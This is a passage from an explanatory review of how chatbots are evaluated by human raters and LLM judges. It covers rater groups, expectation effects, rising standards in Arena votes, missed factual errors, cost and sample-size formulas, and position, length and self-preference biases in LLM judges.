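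Older participants also called more ties on the overall question, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. Tie rates differed much more between questions, at 65% for trust, ethics and safety but only 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people anything to judge safety by, which seems right. A request for a weekend plan, for example, gives neither chatbot much chance to behave unethically. But the question also covered reliability, which raters can't compare without checking what the chatbots wrote, so the 65% doesn't show that the models were equally trustworthy.

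The researchers weighted each group by its share of the census population to estimate what the whole population would prefer. This corrects only for imbalances in recorded characteristics, such as having too many young raters. HUMAINE's weights don't cover education or income, for example.

Recruiting raters in more countries helps little if the raters within each country are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports on 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They chose between replies that expressed different cultural values, and their choices varied substantially within each country.

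### Developers, students and paid raters

A rater's connection to chatbots can affect their verdicts, as can their age. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) reused the 400 dialogues from their ABC-Eval study, in which students had talked to four chatbots of the time. Those students and paid raters had already judged the dialogues. The researchers added two more groups, who rated the same eight qualities using the same instructions.

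| Group | People | Dialogues scored |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had chatted with the bots | 46 | 400 |
| Paid raters | 32 | 400 |
| Students who only read the dialogues | 8 | 228 |
| Chatbot developers | 3 | 177 |

Many students signed up to chat with the bots, but only eight were willing to read other people's conversations, even after repeated appeals.

The groups often disagreed about individual dialogues. On overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.51. Developers agreed with the other groups about as well as any group did, and often better. But when the researchers compared whole chatbots, developers saw much larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did.

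Groups of raters can agree on which chatbot is better but disagree on how much better it is. Suppose students give two chatbots average scores of 3.2 and 3.6, and developers give them 2.6 and 4.0. Both groups prefer the second chatbot, but a company that asked only its developers would greatly overestimate how much users notice the difference. Finch and Choi measured such gaps in standard deviations. For Likert ratings, the other three groups' gaps rarely differed from each other by more than 0.2, which could be mostly chance, but the developers' gaps differed from theirs by more than 0.4 on several qualities. Pairwise comparisons varied more between groups than Likert ratings did.

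Three developers are too few to represent a profession, and one unusually severe person could have produced much of the effect. The effect is still plausible, because looking for faults is part of a chatbot developer's job, and expert readers of fiction also had much firmer views than general readers. The researchers advise against using developers to find out what ordinary users think, which is sensible even with so little evidence.

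The researchers recommend outside readers for the more factual qualities. On consistency and informativeness, the gaps that paid raters saw between chatbots were closer to those seen by students who read the conversations than to those seen by students who had held them. The researchers explain this by saying that taking part makes people less objective. That could be so, though agreement between two groups of outsiders doesn't show that the outsiders were right.

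### What raters have heard about the model

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how the description of a model affects people's ratings of it. Each of 162 participants was assigned one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page gave a model's name, release year and ability scores. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a better model than the one they would use for another third, and described a worse one for the rest.

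Participants rated the model after reading the page and before using it.

| The page described | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A better model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A worse model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Afterwards they rated it again. People who had expected too much lowered their ratings and people who had expected too little raised them, but a gap remained.

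The description also changed how people worked. When working on the acronyms, people who expected a better model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and their final answers stayed closer to the model's wording, while those who expected a worse model treated it more as a partner. But the description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which was better when the actual model was stronger.

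Morabito and colleagues also looked at what made people change their minds about a model. The quality of their finished work was almost unrelated to these changes, with standardised effects of −0.01 on the usefulness scale and 0.11 on the intelligence scale. Whether the model had met their expectations was strongly related, with effects of 0.47 and 0.50. The researchers conclude that users' ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself."

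That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human graders, who agreed with one another no better. Noisy grades make a real connection look weaker, so quality may have mattered more than it appeared to. Expectations and impressions also came from the same people in the same session, which makes a strong link between them less surprising.

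The result applies most directly to ratings from people who know which model they are using, as in a satisfaction survey or an app that asks for a thumbs up. It applies much less to Arena's blind votes, because a description of a model can't lead visitors to favor its reply when they don't know which reply it wrote. High expectations of chatbots in general would apply to both replies.

Blinding can still fail if voters recognise a model from its writing. Arena's filter for visitors who try to find out a model's name can't detect someone who knows the style of a chatbot they use every day. Morabito and colleagues say this leaves the value of hiding names an open question. They suggest asking raters beforehand what they expect, so researchers can adjust for it.

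### Rising standards

Hiding names also can't stop voters' general expectations from rising as they get used to better chatbots, so they may reject replies that would once have impressed them. Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes between models that had not changed, which were either dated, fixed versions published by companies or finished models that anyone could download.

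For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

In 2024, the period with most of the data, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but voters' preferences between the models were much steadier. The stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over time. Its share of these votes had fallen in the months just after May 2023, but those months had few votes and few models.

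A simple model explains how one kind of verdict can drift while the other stays put. Suppose a voter sees two replies of quality q_A and q_B, and accepts a reply only if it reaches some threshold r. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better reply. If the replies are worth 6 and 5 out of 10 and the threshold is 5, the first reply wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the verdict becomes "both are bad", although the voter still thinks the first reply is better. The same would happen if the threshold stayed at 5 and the voter started reading more carefully and found enough flaws to mark both replies down. The votes can't show which of these happened.

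The verdicts could also have become harsher because people asked harder questions or because fussier people joined the site. Chen and colleagues still found the rise after checking several such explanations.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
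| Same voter and same pair of models | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 |

The last row shows that people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from the start than people who first voted in 2023, so using Arena can't have made them harsher. They had probably used better chatbots elsewhere. But prompts may also have become harder in ways the public records don't capture, because the records contain only labels for features such as language and difficulty, not the prompts themselves. The researchers also identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

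A site can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in use as a reference. Suppose "both are bad" accounts for 15% of the votes on an old chatbot in January and 23% in June. Its maker might conclude that something has gone wrong with it. But suppose the share also rises from 17% to 24% in comparisons between other unchanged models:

Corrected change = (23 − 15) − (24 − 17) = 1 point

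Seven of the eight points come from whatever affected all the unchanged models, so the chatbot itself has hardly declined, if at all. Chen and colleagues applied this correction to 18 models, each time estimating the drift only from pairs that didn't include the model in question. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction removes only drift that the models share, and three of the 18 still had a significant rise afterwards. It also works only while the site keeps old models running. Showing raters the same saved prompts and replies every few months would be a stricter check, because the questions couldn't change either.

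A measure of satisfaction can miss real progress unless it is corrected for raters' rising expectations. An average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The later voters were not necessarily wrong, since a reply that was good for 2023 may be poor when a better chatbot is available. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the raw and corrected figures together.

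When voters' standards rise, the order of Arena's ranking mostly stays the same, but the gaps between models can shrink, because Arena counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, meaning those that pick a winner. If 64% of votes are decisive, it scores about 60.7% and leads by 75 rating points. If voters become harsher without changing their preferences between the two models, and the decisive share falls to 56%, it scores about 59.3% and leads by 66.

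The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether voters have gone on getting harsher since.

### Errors that sound right

A rater would have no reason to suspect that the opening time in Reply B is wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the 2023 study that paired some replies with the wrong request, also tested how well raters catch factual errors like this one and how much they care about them.

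One group of raters gave replies an overall score, and another marked specific faults in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they are harder to spot than refusals and many raters missed them.

The researchers then instructed the models, without telling the raters, to write either with authority or with caution, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The paid raters found too few factual errors overall, and missed more in the assertive replies than in the cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious replies had fewer factual errors than ordinary replies, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the raters thought the cautious replies contained more errors than ordinary ones.

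Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Raters may reward a confident tone, or better replies may tend to sound more confident. The researchers knew what they were looking for when they checked for errors themselves, so their error counts aren't a neutral standard either.

Newer studies suggest the problem remains. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong version of the gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, roughly the opposite of what it needs. Participants had to look at the answer for at least 30 seconds. They rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 on average on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.78 for correct ones.

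Some of the answers came with a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a label or a percentage. Signs of high confidence raised accuracy ratings about as much as correctness did, whether or not the answer was right. Participants mostly failed to detect accuracy, although they cared a great deal about it. Once they learned the truth, their trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points on average if it had been wrong and rose by 0.45 if it had been right. The researchers prepared the answers in advance, so the study tests people's judgement rather than any particular model.

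Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that people did better than Warren's participants at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write true and deliberately false answers to the same questions, then showed 18 answers to each of 599 people. On a 5-point scale, participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, a gap five times as large as Warren's. They could compare answers, whereas Warren's participants saw only one. The deliberately false answers may also have been easier to spot than the models' natural mistakes. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

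But people preferred a false answer to no answer even when they noticed the error. In Nahar's study, false answers averaged about 3.0 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 1.2 for a plain refusal. Giving a reason for the refusal raised its score to 1.9 at best. If Arena voters feel the same way, they will prefer a chatbot that makes up the market's opening time to one that admits it doesn't know.

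*Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimates how strongly a reply's traits are associated with winning Arena votes. Factual correctness had a strength of 0.11 and confident statements 0.10, while admitting limits or uncertainty had −0.05. Correct replies may sound more confident, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 real conversations and found 12 replies containing factual claims. Nine of those replies had at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

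Most users aren't experts on what they ask about, and a longer conversation may not help them judge the answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss hard questions with a language model that had been either always right or always wrong in earlier conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference. People who answered these two-option questions alone were right only 47% of the time, so raters should do better on subjects they know.

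Asking raters to pay more attention to accuracy is therefore unlikely to be enough, because they need the facts, or the time and means to look them up. In a study of weekend plans, the researcher could find out when the market opens and tell every rater before they choose. Arena can't easily do the same, because its visitors write their own prompts and nobody has checked the answers.

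## What human evaluation costs and how many ratings are needed

Raters who look things up need more time, and somebody usually has to pay for it. The cost of an evaluation depends mostly on how long each judgement takes, what raters earn, how many dialogues they judge and how many people judge each one. Collecting the dialogues, training raters and replacing bad work add to the bill:

Cost = collection + training + (dialogues × raters per dialogue × hours per judgement × hourly pay) ÷ (1 − share rejected)

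The final division assumes that the researcher pays for rejected ratings and buys replacements. In one run by Ji and colleagues, 44% of workers failed a check that used a broken chatbot to catch careless workers. At that rate, each usable rating costs nearly 1.8 times its listed price.

### The bill for one study

The ABC-Eval study reported median times for four rating formats used on the same dialogues. The table shows their cost at $20 an hour, the rate Finch and colleagues aimed to pay professional raters.

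| Format | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Likert ratings of a whole dialogue | 2.8 | $0.93 |
| Comparison of two dialogues | 4.4 | $1.47 |
| Behaviour labels (the recommended set) | 15.2 | $5.07 |
| Likert ratings of every turn | 19.9 | $6.63 |

The paper reports comparison time in minutes per dialogue, but its cost estimates are consistent only if the 4.4 minutes is for a pair of dialogues. Rating every turn is slow because raters scored about 15 chatbot turns per dialogue on eight qualities each, for a total of about 120 scores.

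Suppose a researcher compares two chatbots using 100 dialogues from each, with three raters per dialogue. Finch's students took about eight minutes to chat through each dialogue, so at $20 an hour the 200 dialogues cost $540. The 600 whole-dialogue ratings cost $560, or $700 if the researcher rejects a fifth of them. Training 20 raters for 15 minutes each adds $100, so the total is $1,340 with the rejected ratings included. If raters instead give Likert ratings for every turn, the total is about $5,600.

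Neither figure includes platform fees or the researchers' time, which can be considerable in a study with as much piloting and rater training as ABC-Eval.

Finch and colleagues also tried cheaper raters. They offered students and Mechanical Turk workers about $10 an hour, and gave each group five dialogues to label as a trial. After two weeks, only the professionals had finished. Too few students took part, and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. Pay may partly explain the difference, but the labelling company had also picked its 125 raters for their good work on earlier projects.

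In the HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues paid members of the public £9 an hour, the rate Prolific recommended. At that rate, a 4.4-minute comparison costs £0.66. Specialists presumably cost much more, but most papers don't report pay. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people judged long computer-written texts. Half of the papers that described their raters had used experts in the subject, but only 29% of all the papers gave any information about pay. If specialists were paid $100 an hour, each price in the table would be five times as high.

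### Telling 55% from 50%

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. If 100 people each choose once, the study has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant preference, but with 25 people the chance is only about 30%.

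Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must choose the same chatbot for the result to be significant. So any study of this size that finds a significant lead for the better chatbot will overstate its true 65% support. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see larger leads than bigger studies would find.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of comparisons needed, leaving out ties:

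n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (4 × margin²)

The margin is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. For a true win rate of 55%, the margin is 0.05 and n is about 785. The table shows the cost of detecting several win rates, based on ABC-Eval's times and a rate of $20 an hour.

| True win rate | Comparisons | Cost with existing dialogues | Cost with two new dialogues per comparison |
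|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 88 | $130 | $600 |
| 55% | 785 | $1,150 | $5,400 |
| 52% | 4,906 | $7,200 | $33,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $28,800 | $134,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The margin in the last row is roughly the gap between first and second place on Arena in late November 2026, so few research groups could afford to confirm that ranking with paid raters.

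A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Lee examined 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. In six pairs, the win rate was between 40% and 60%, and a typical pair in this group needed about 500 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the others were easy to separate, since the stronger model in the median pair won about 82% of the time. Closely matched current models would be much harder to separate.

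Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons and putting the result into the formula. But a pilot of 50 that gives a 56% win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 65%. It is safer to decide beforehand what difference would matter to users and pay for enough comparisons to detect it.

Lee also argues that a fixed, carefully chosen set of prompts makes differences easier to detect than Arena's open-ended ones. For model pairs that appeared in both Arena and MT-Bench, which uses fixed prompts, preferences varied less from prompt to prompt in MT-Bench. But across all the pairs in each data set, the median margin was smaller in MT-Bench (0.285 compared with 0.321), and so was the margin among the closest tenth of pairs. The advantage of fixed prompts is therefore far from established, though the smaller margins don't refute Lee's argument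 because the two sets contain different pairs.

### When another rating adds little

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent. If ten people compare the same two weekend plans, the researcher learns a lot about those plans but little about how the chatbots handle other requests. If one rater who dislikes long replies makes ten comparisons, they will probably choose the chatbot with shorter replies every time, so the tenth vote adds little to the first.

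A standard correction estimates how many independent comparisons a set is worth:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of comparisons per person (or per prompt), and ρ is the correlation between comparisons by the same person. Suppose ρ is 0.1. If 785 people make one comparison each, the result is equivalent to 785 independent comparisons. If 157 people make five each, it is equivalent to 561, and if five people make 157 each, it is equivalent to only 47. Five raters would stay below the equivalent of 50 however many comparisons they made, because more comparisons from the same people don't show how anyone else would vote.

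In ACUTE-Eval, Li and colleagues allowed each worker only a few comparisons because their early trials had shown that limiting any one worker's influence was important for reproducing results. Lee found that repeated prompts had almost no similar effect on Arena's votes, because visitors write their own prompts, but didn't test whether repeated votes by the same visitor did.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found instead that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item sometimes gave more reproducible results than rating more items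 fewer times on the same budget. The best split probably depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Rating more items is better for estimating a chatbot's average score, but estimating how much people disagree about a reply requires many raters for that reply.

Raters' individual habits also affect how many raters are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for how each rater behaves across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one data set and from 9 to 20 in another.

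For average scores, the answer also depends on what a new dialogue costs. If every rating comes from a different person, the cheapest number of raters per dialogue is:

Raters = √((cost of a dialogue ÷ cost of a rating) × (rater noise ÷ real variation between dialogues))

In ABC-Eval, collecting a new dialogue cost about 2.9 times as much as having a whole dialogue rated on a Likert scale, at the same hourly pay. In Müller and colleagues' study of film recommendations, real differences between dialogues accounted for 12% to 30% of the variation in a single rater's scores for two of the qualities. Together, these figures suggest that roughly three to five raters per dialogue is best when the dialogues must be newly collected. If plenty of dialogues already exist, one rater each is best.

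### Small studies, then and now

Card and colleagues examined 41 papers from a leading language-technology conference in 2019 that used Likert ratings to compare a new program with an older one. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters per item. They then used several large data sets to estimate how much ratings vary between raters and between items, and simulated thousands of such experiments with that variation.

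With the variation in most of those data sets, three raters and 100 items were too few to detect a difference between programs of less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which would be a very large gap between two decent chatbots. Even when raters and items varied less, detecting a gap of 0.2 points on a five-point scale took ten or more raters for each of 100 items.

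The papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei and colleagues read show little improvement. The median study had 170 items and three raters, and none of the 284 papers used a power calculation to choose its sample size. If the 170 items were independent comparisons, the study would have 80% power only to detect a win rate of about 61% or more. Just 9% of the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests. In a trial, the people who coded the papers agreed on only 81% of yes-or-no questions (a kappa of 0.51), so the exact percentages are uncertain. But coding errors are unlikely to have hidden widespread use of power calculations.

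Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this kind of research. Mei's team used language models to sort a larger collection of papers and found that, among those on generating long texts at one major conference, the share with human evaluation fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. Cost may be one reason, though the study didn't test that.

### Cheaper ratings and their price

Evaluators can save money by collecting fewer votes on comparisons with predictable results. If one chatbot nearly always beats another, an extra vote between them is less informative than a vote between two closely matched chatbots. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule for Arena that favours the pairs whose confidence intervals would shrink most with one more vote. If the votes on two pairs are equally variable, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400.

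In a simulation based on Arena's votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. For leaderboard scores, the saving was only 5% (16,400 votes instead of 17,200). Other methods may save more. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that a Swiss tournament, which pairs contestants with similar records, needed substantially fewer ratings than random pairing when feedback was scarce.

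Choosing pairs this way can distort the scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the votes exactly, the pairs that voters see most often have too much influence on the result. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, but this also gives more weight to a careless vote on a rarely shown pair.

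Researchers can also choose which prompts or models get the most ratings. Lee proves that choosing prompts can't make up for a study's small size when the difference between two chatbots is spread thinly over many kinds of request. It helps only when a few kinds of request account for most of the difference. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) finds that choosing models and choosing test items can work together. But items picked because they separate the models may not resemble what users ask.

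Reusing old transcripts saves more. At the times reported in ABC-Eval, collecting two new dialogues accounts for nearly four fifths of the cost of a comparison. ACUTE-Eval let Li and colleagues compare new chatbots with conversations from earlier papers, without paying anyone to talk to the old chatbots again. But the users in those papers may have had different instructions or interests, so a chatbot could win because it had livelier partners. Letting chatbots talk to themselves is cheaper still, but it unfairly hurt one chatbot's results in the ACUTE-Eval study.

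Arena gives its voters free use of the models instead of paying them. At four minutes a vote and $20 an hour, its 82 million votes would have cost about $109 million. To check vote quality, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 comparisons without seeing the models' names. The students looked up facts and took three to five minutes per comparison. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

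Those mistakes make good models look less dominant. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 13B in 81% of the visitors' votes but in 87% and 89% of the two students' judgements. Because the required number of votes depends on the square of the margin, detecting the smaller margin takes about 50% more votes. Arena can easily collect the extra votes. It has less control over who volunteers, and Chiang and colleagues expect most of its visitors to be hobbyists and researchers.

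Software can also screen raters while they work. In HUMAINE, a small OpenAI model checked for one-word messages, repeated pasting and other signs of low effort, and warned participants who showed them. The researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. This screening costs very little, but it checks how people chat rather than how they judge. It can miss someone who chats attentively and then picks a winner at random, and it can wrongly flag a careful rater who types very little.

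Using a language model for some of the ratings can cut costs further, but people have to check the model first. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends having at least three people rate 50 to 100 examples, which would cost $140 to $280 for whole-dialogue Likert ratings at $20 an hour.

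## Language models as substitute raters

An LLM judge can compare two replies in seconds and without fatigue, so developers now use LLM judges for many comparisons that people would once have made. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that human rating is especially hard to use when a developer must evaluate a model continuously during training. How well LLM judges' verdicts match people's depends a good deal on which quality they assess.

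### One comparison, step by step

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. In the study, the judge receives a single prompt containing instructions, the user's question and two replies. The instructions are to judge the replies by a rubric of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore their order and length. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as a code for the first reply, the second reply or a tie.

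For the two weekend plans, the prompt would include the whole dialogue, so that the judge has the woman's early remark about being vegetarian. Suppose Reply A comes first and the judge chooses Reply B because of the steakhouse. The program then sends the same prompt with the replies swapped. Reply B wins if the judge chooses it again, and the program records a tie if the judge switches to Reply A. Sending only one prompt per comparison, with the replies in random order, halves the number of prompts. Individual verdicts are still biased, but the bias balances out over many comparisons.

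Putting the whole dialogue in one prompt matters because when Zheng and colleagues split the two turns of a conversation into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes mixed up what each chatbot had said earlier.

A judge can also score one reply at a time, from 1 to 10. This needs far fewer judgments when there are many chatbots, but it may miss small differences.

### Agreement with people on MT-Bench

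Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench to test their judges. It is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, role-play and mathematics. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person, and how often two people agreed with each other.

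| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| **Ties left out** | | |
| First turn | 85% | 81% |
| Second turn | 85% | 82% |
| **Ties counted** | | |
| First turn | 66% | 63% |
| Second turn | 66% | 67% |

The 85% agreement rate became the usual argument for LLM judges, but it leaves out more than a third of the comparisons. Random guessing would score 50% on the comparisons that remain, or 33% if ties were counted.

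GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no better a judge than a careful person. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular reply 90% of the time. Two people then agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but a judge that always picks the more popular reply agrees with each of them 90% of the time. The judge agrees more often because its choices aren't affected by one person's quirks and lapses.

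The choice of models also raised the agreement rate between GPT-4 and people, which was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the comparisons were easy. Comparisons between two of today's leading chatbots would mostly be hard.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. These participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out things they had missed or may just have been persuasive, and the study can't show which.

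### Order, length and a judge's own writing

Zheng and colleagues found several biases that researchers still report. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three language models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude v1 only 24%. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer that came first. The test was difficult because the two answers were often almost equally good. Adding three sample judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

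To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword every item, and put the reworded items above the originals. This doubled each list's length without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

Arena's votes showed that people like long answers too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found the same pattern in the MT-Bench votes of both GPT-4 and the human raters. A judge that predicted human votes perfectly would therefore reproduce any length bias in those votes.

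The evidence that judges favour their own writing was weaker at first. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They left the question open. Later work points more clearly towards a bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that they tended to score their own replies higher. The judges' verdicts also changed with the order of the replies, and even more with their length.

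A simple precaution is never to use an LLM judge to rate models from its own company. This doesn't help if models from different companies have similar preferences, which could explain why an LLM judge favoured AI-written stories far more than human readers did.

Model judges can also repeat errors from the replies they read. In one MT-Bench example, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 got the correct total of $280 when asked separately. As a judge, it added the same three amounts up to $295 and approved a reply that gave that figure. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the replies in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Telling it to solve the problem before judging cut this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt, then showing it that solution as a reference, cut it to 3. For the weekend plans, an evaluator could put the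 market's real opening time in the prompt.

### Which qualities judges assess well

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with people on 1,182 chatbot answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people scored each answer on its task quality (whether it met the checkable requirements of the request), its language, and whether it contained hallucinations (invented claims). The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

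| | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

For language and hallucinations, the model judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. They apparently shared standards that the human raters didn't. Averaging the scores of several judges is a common way to make verdicts more dependable, but it removes only errors that differ from judge to judge. When Mukherjee and colleagues combined judges, the average moved towards what the judges had in common, not towards the human scores.

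The researchers also show how easily a study can make judges look better than people. If they had compared each judge with the average of all three people, the correlation for task quality would have been 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. But that comparison would have favored the judges, because an average is less noisy than one person's score. Claims that a judge has "reached human agreement" are worth checking for this mismatch.

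Mukherjee and colleagues classify hallucination as a subjective quality, which seems odd because a claim is usually either true or invented. The low agreement between their raters suggests that they found the claims hard to check. In *MEDAL*, where raters could look facts up, they agreed closely on factual errors, and LLM judges detected these errors almost as well as humans did.

The *MEDAL* judges did much worse on other faults. Mendonça and colleagues gave six models the same guidelines as their human raters and had them assess dialogues in six languages. On overall quality, the judges' scores had correlations between 0.27 and 0.45 with people's. Even the best judges were poor at detecting a lack of empathy, a lack of common sense, or an irrelevant reply. Their F1 scores for these faults were below 0.4. F1 combines how many faults a judge finds with how often its accusations are right:

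F1 = 2 × correct accusations ÷ (real faults + all accusations)

DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above 0.95 at recognising dialogues with no problem of empathy or common sense, but below 0.20 at finding the ones with a problem. A judge that is poor at finding faults can still score very well on the dialogues without them, because there are so many. For example, if 20 dialogues lack empathy and a judge flags 15, but only 6 of those correctly, its F1 for finding the faulty dialogues is 12 ÷ 35, or 0.34.

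Two features of *MEDAL* complicate the result. GPT-4.1 helped choose the dialogues by flagging faults in them, so the set probably contains too many faults that GPT-4.1 can detect. The simulated users may also have made judging harder, because a real user who felt ignored might complain, which would give the judge a clue.

Small models have similar trouble as judges. For a 2025 competition in scoring dialogues on ten qualities, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting*, used models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, whose scores correlated only modestly with human ratings. They chose the prompt, the model and the part of the dialogue separately for each quality. For empathy, showing the judge only the last 40% of the conversation worked best. That may be enough to assess tone, but a judge that never received the woman's remark about her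 diet couldn't recognize that the steakhouse was a poor suggestion. The competition's data were also poor, because only one person had rated each dialogue and the scales differed between the practice and test dialogues.

### Good averages from poor single verdicts

A language model judge can be unreliable on individual prompts and still give the right average. Suppose people prefer one chatbot's reply on 60% of prompts, and the judge also prefers that chatbot on 60% of prompts, but its choices are independent of theirs. The judge and the people agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of prompts, hardly better than tossing a coin, but both give the chatbot a 60% win rate.

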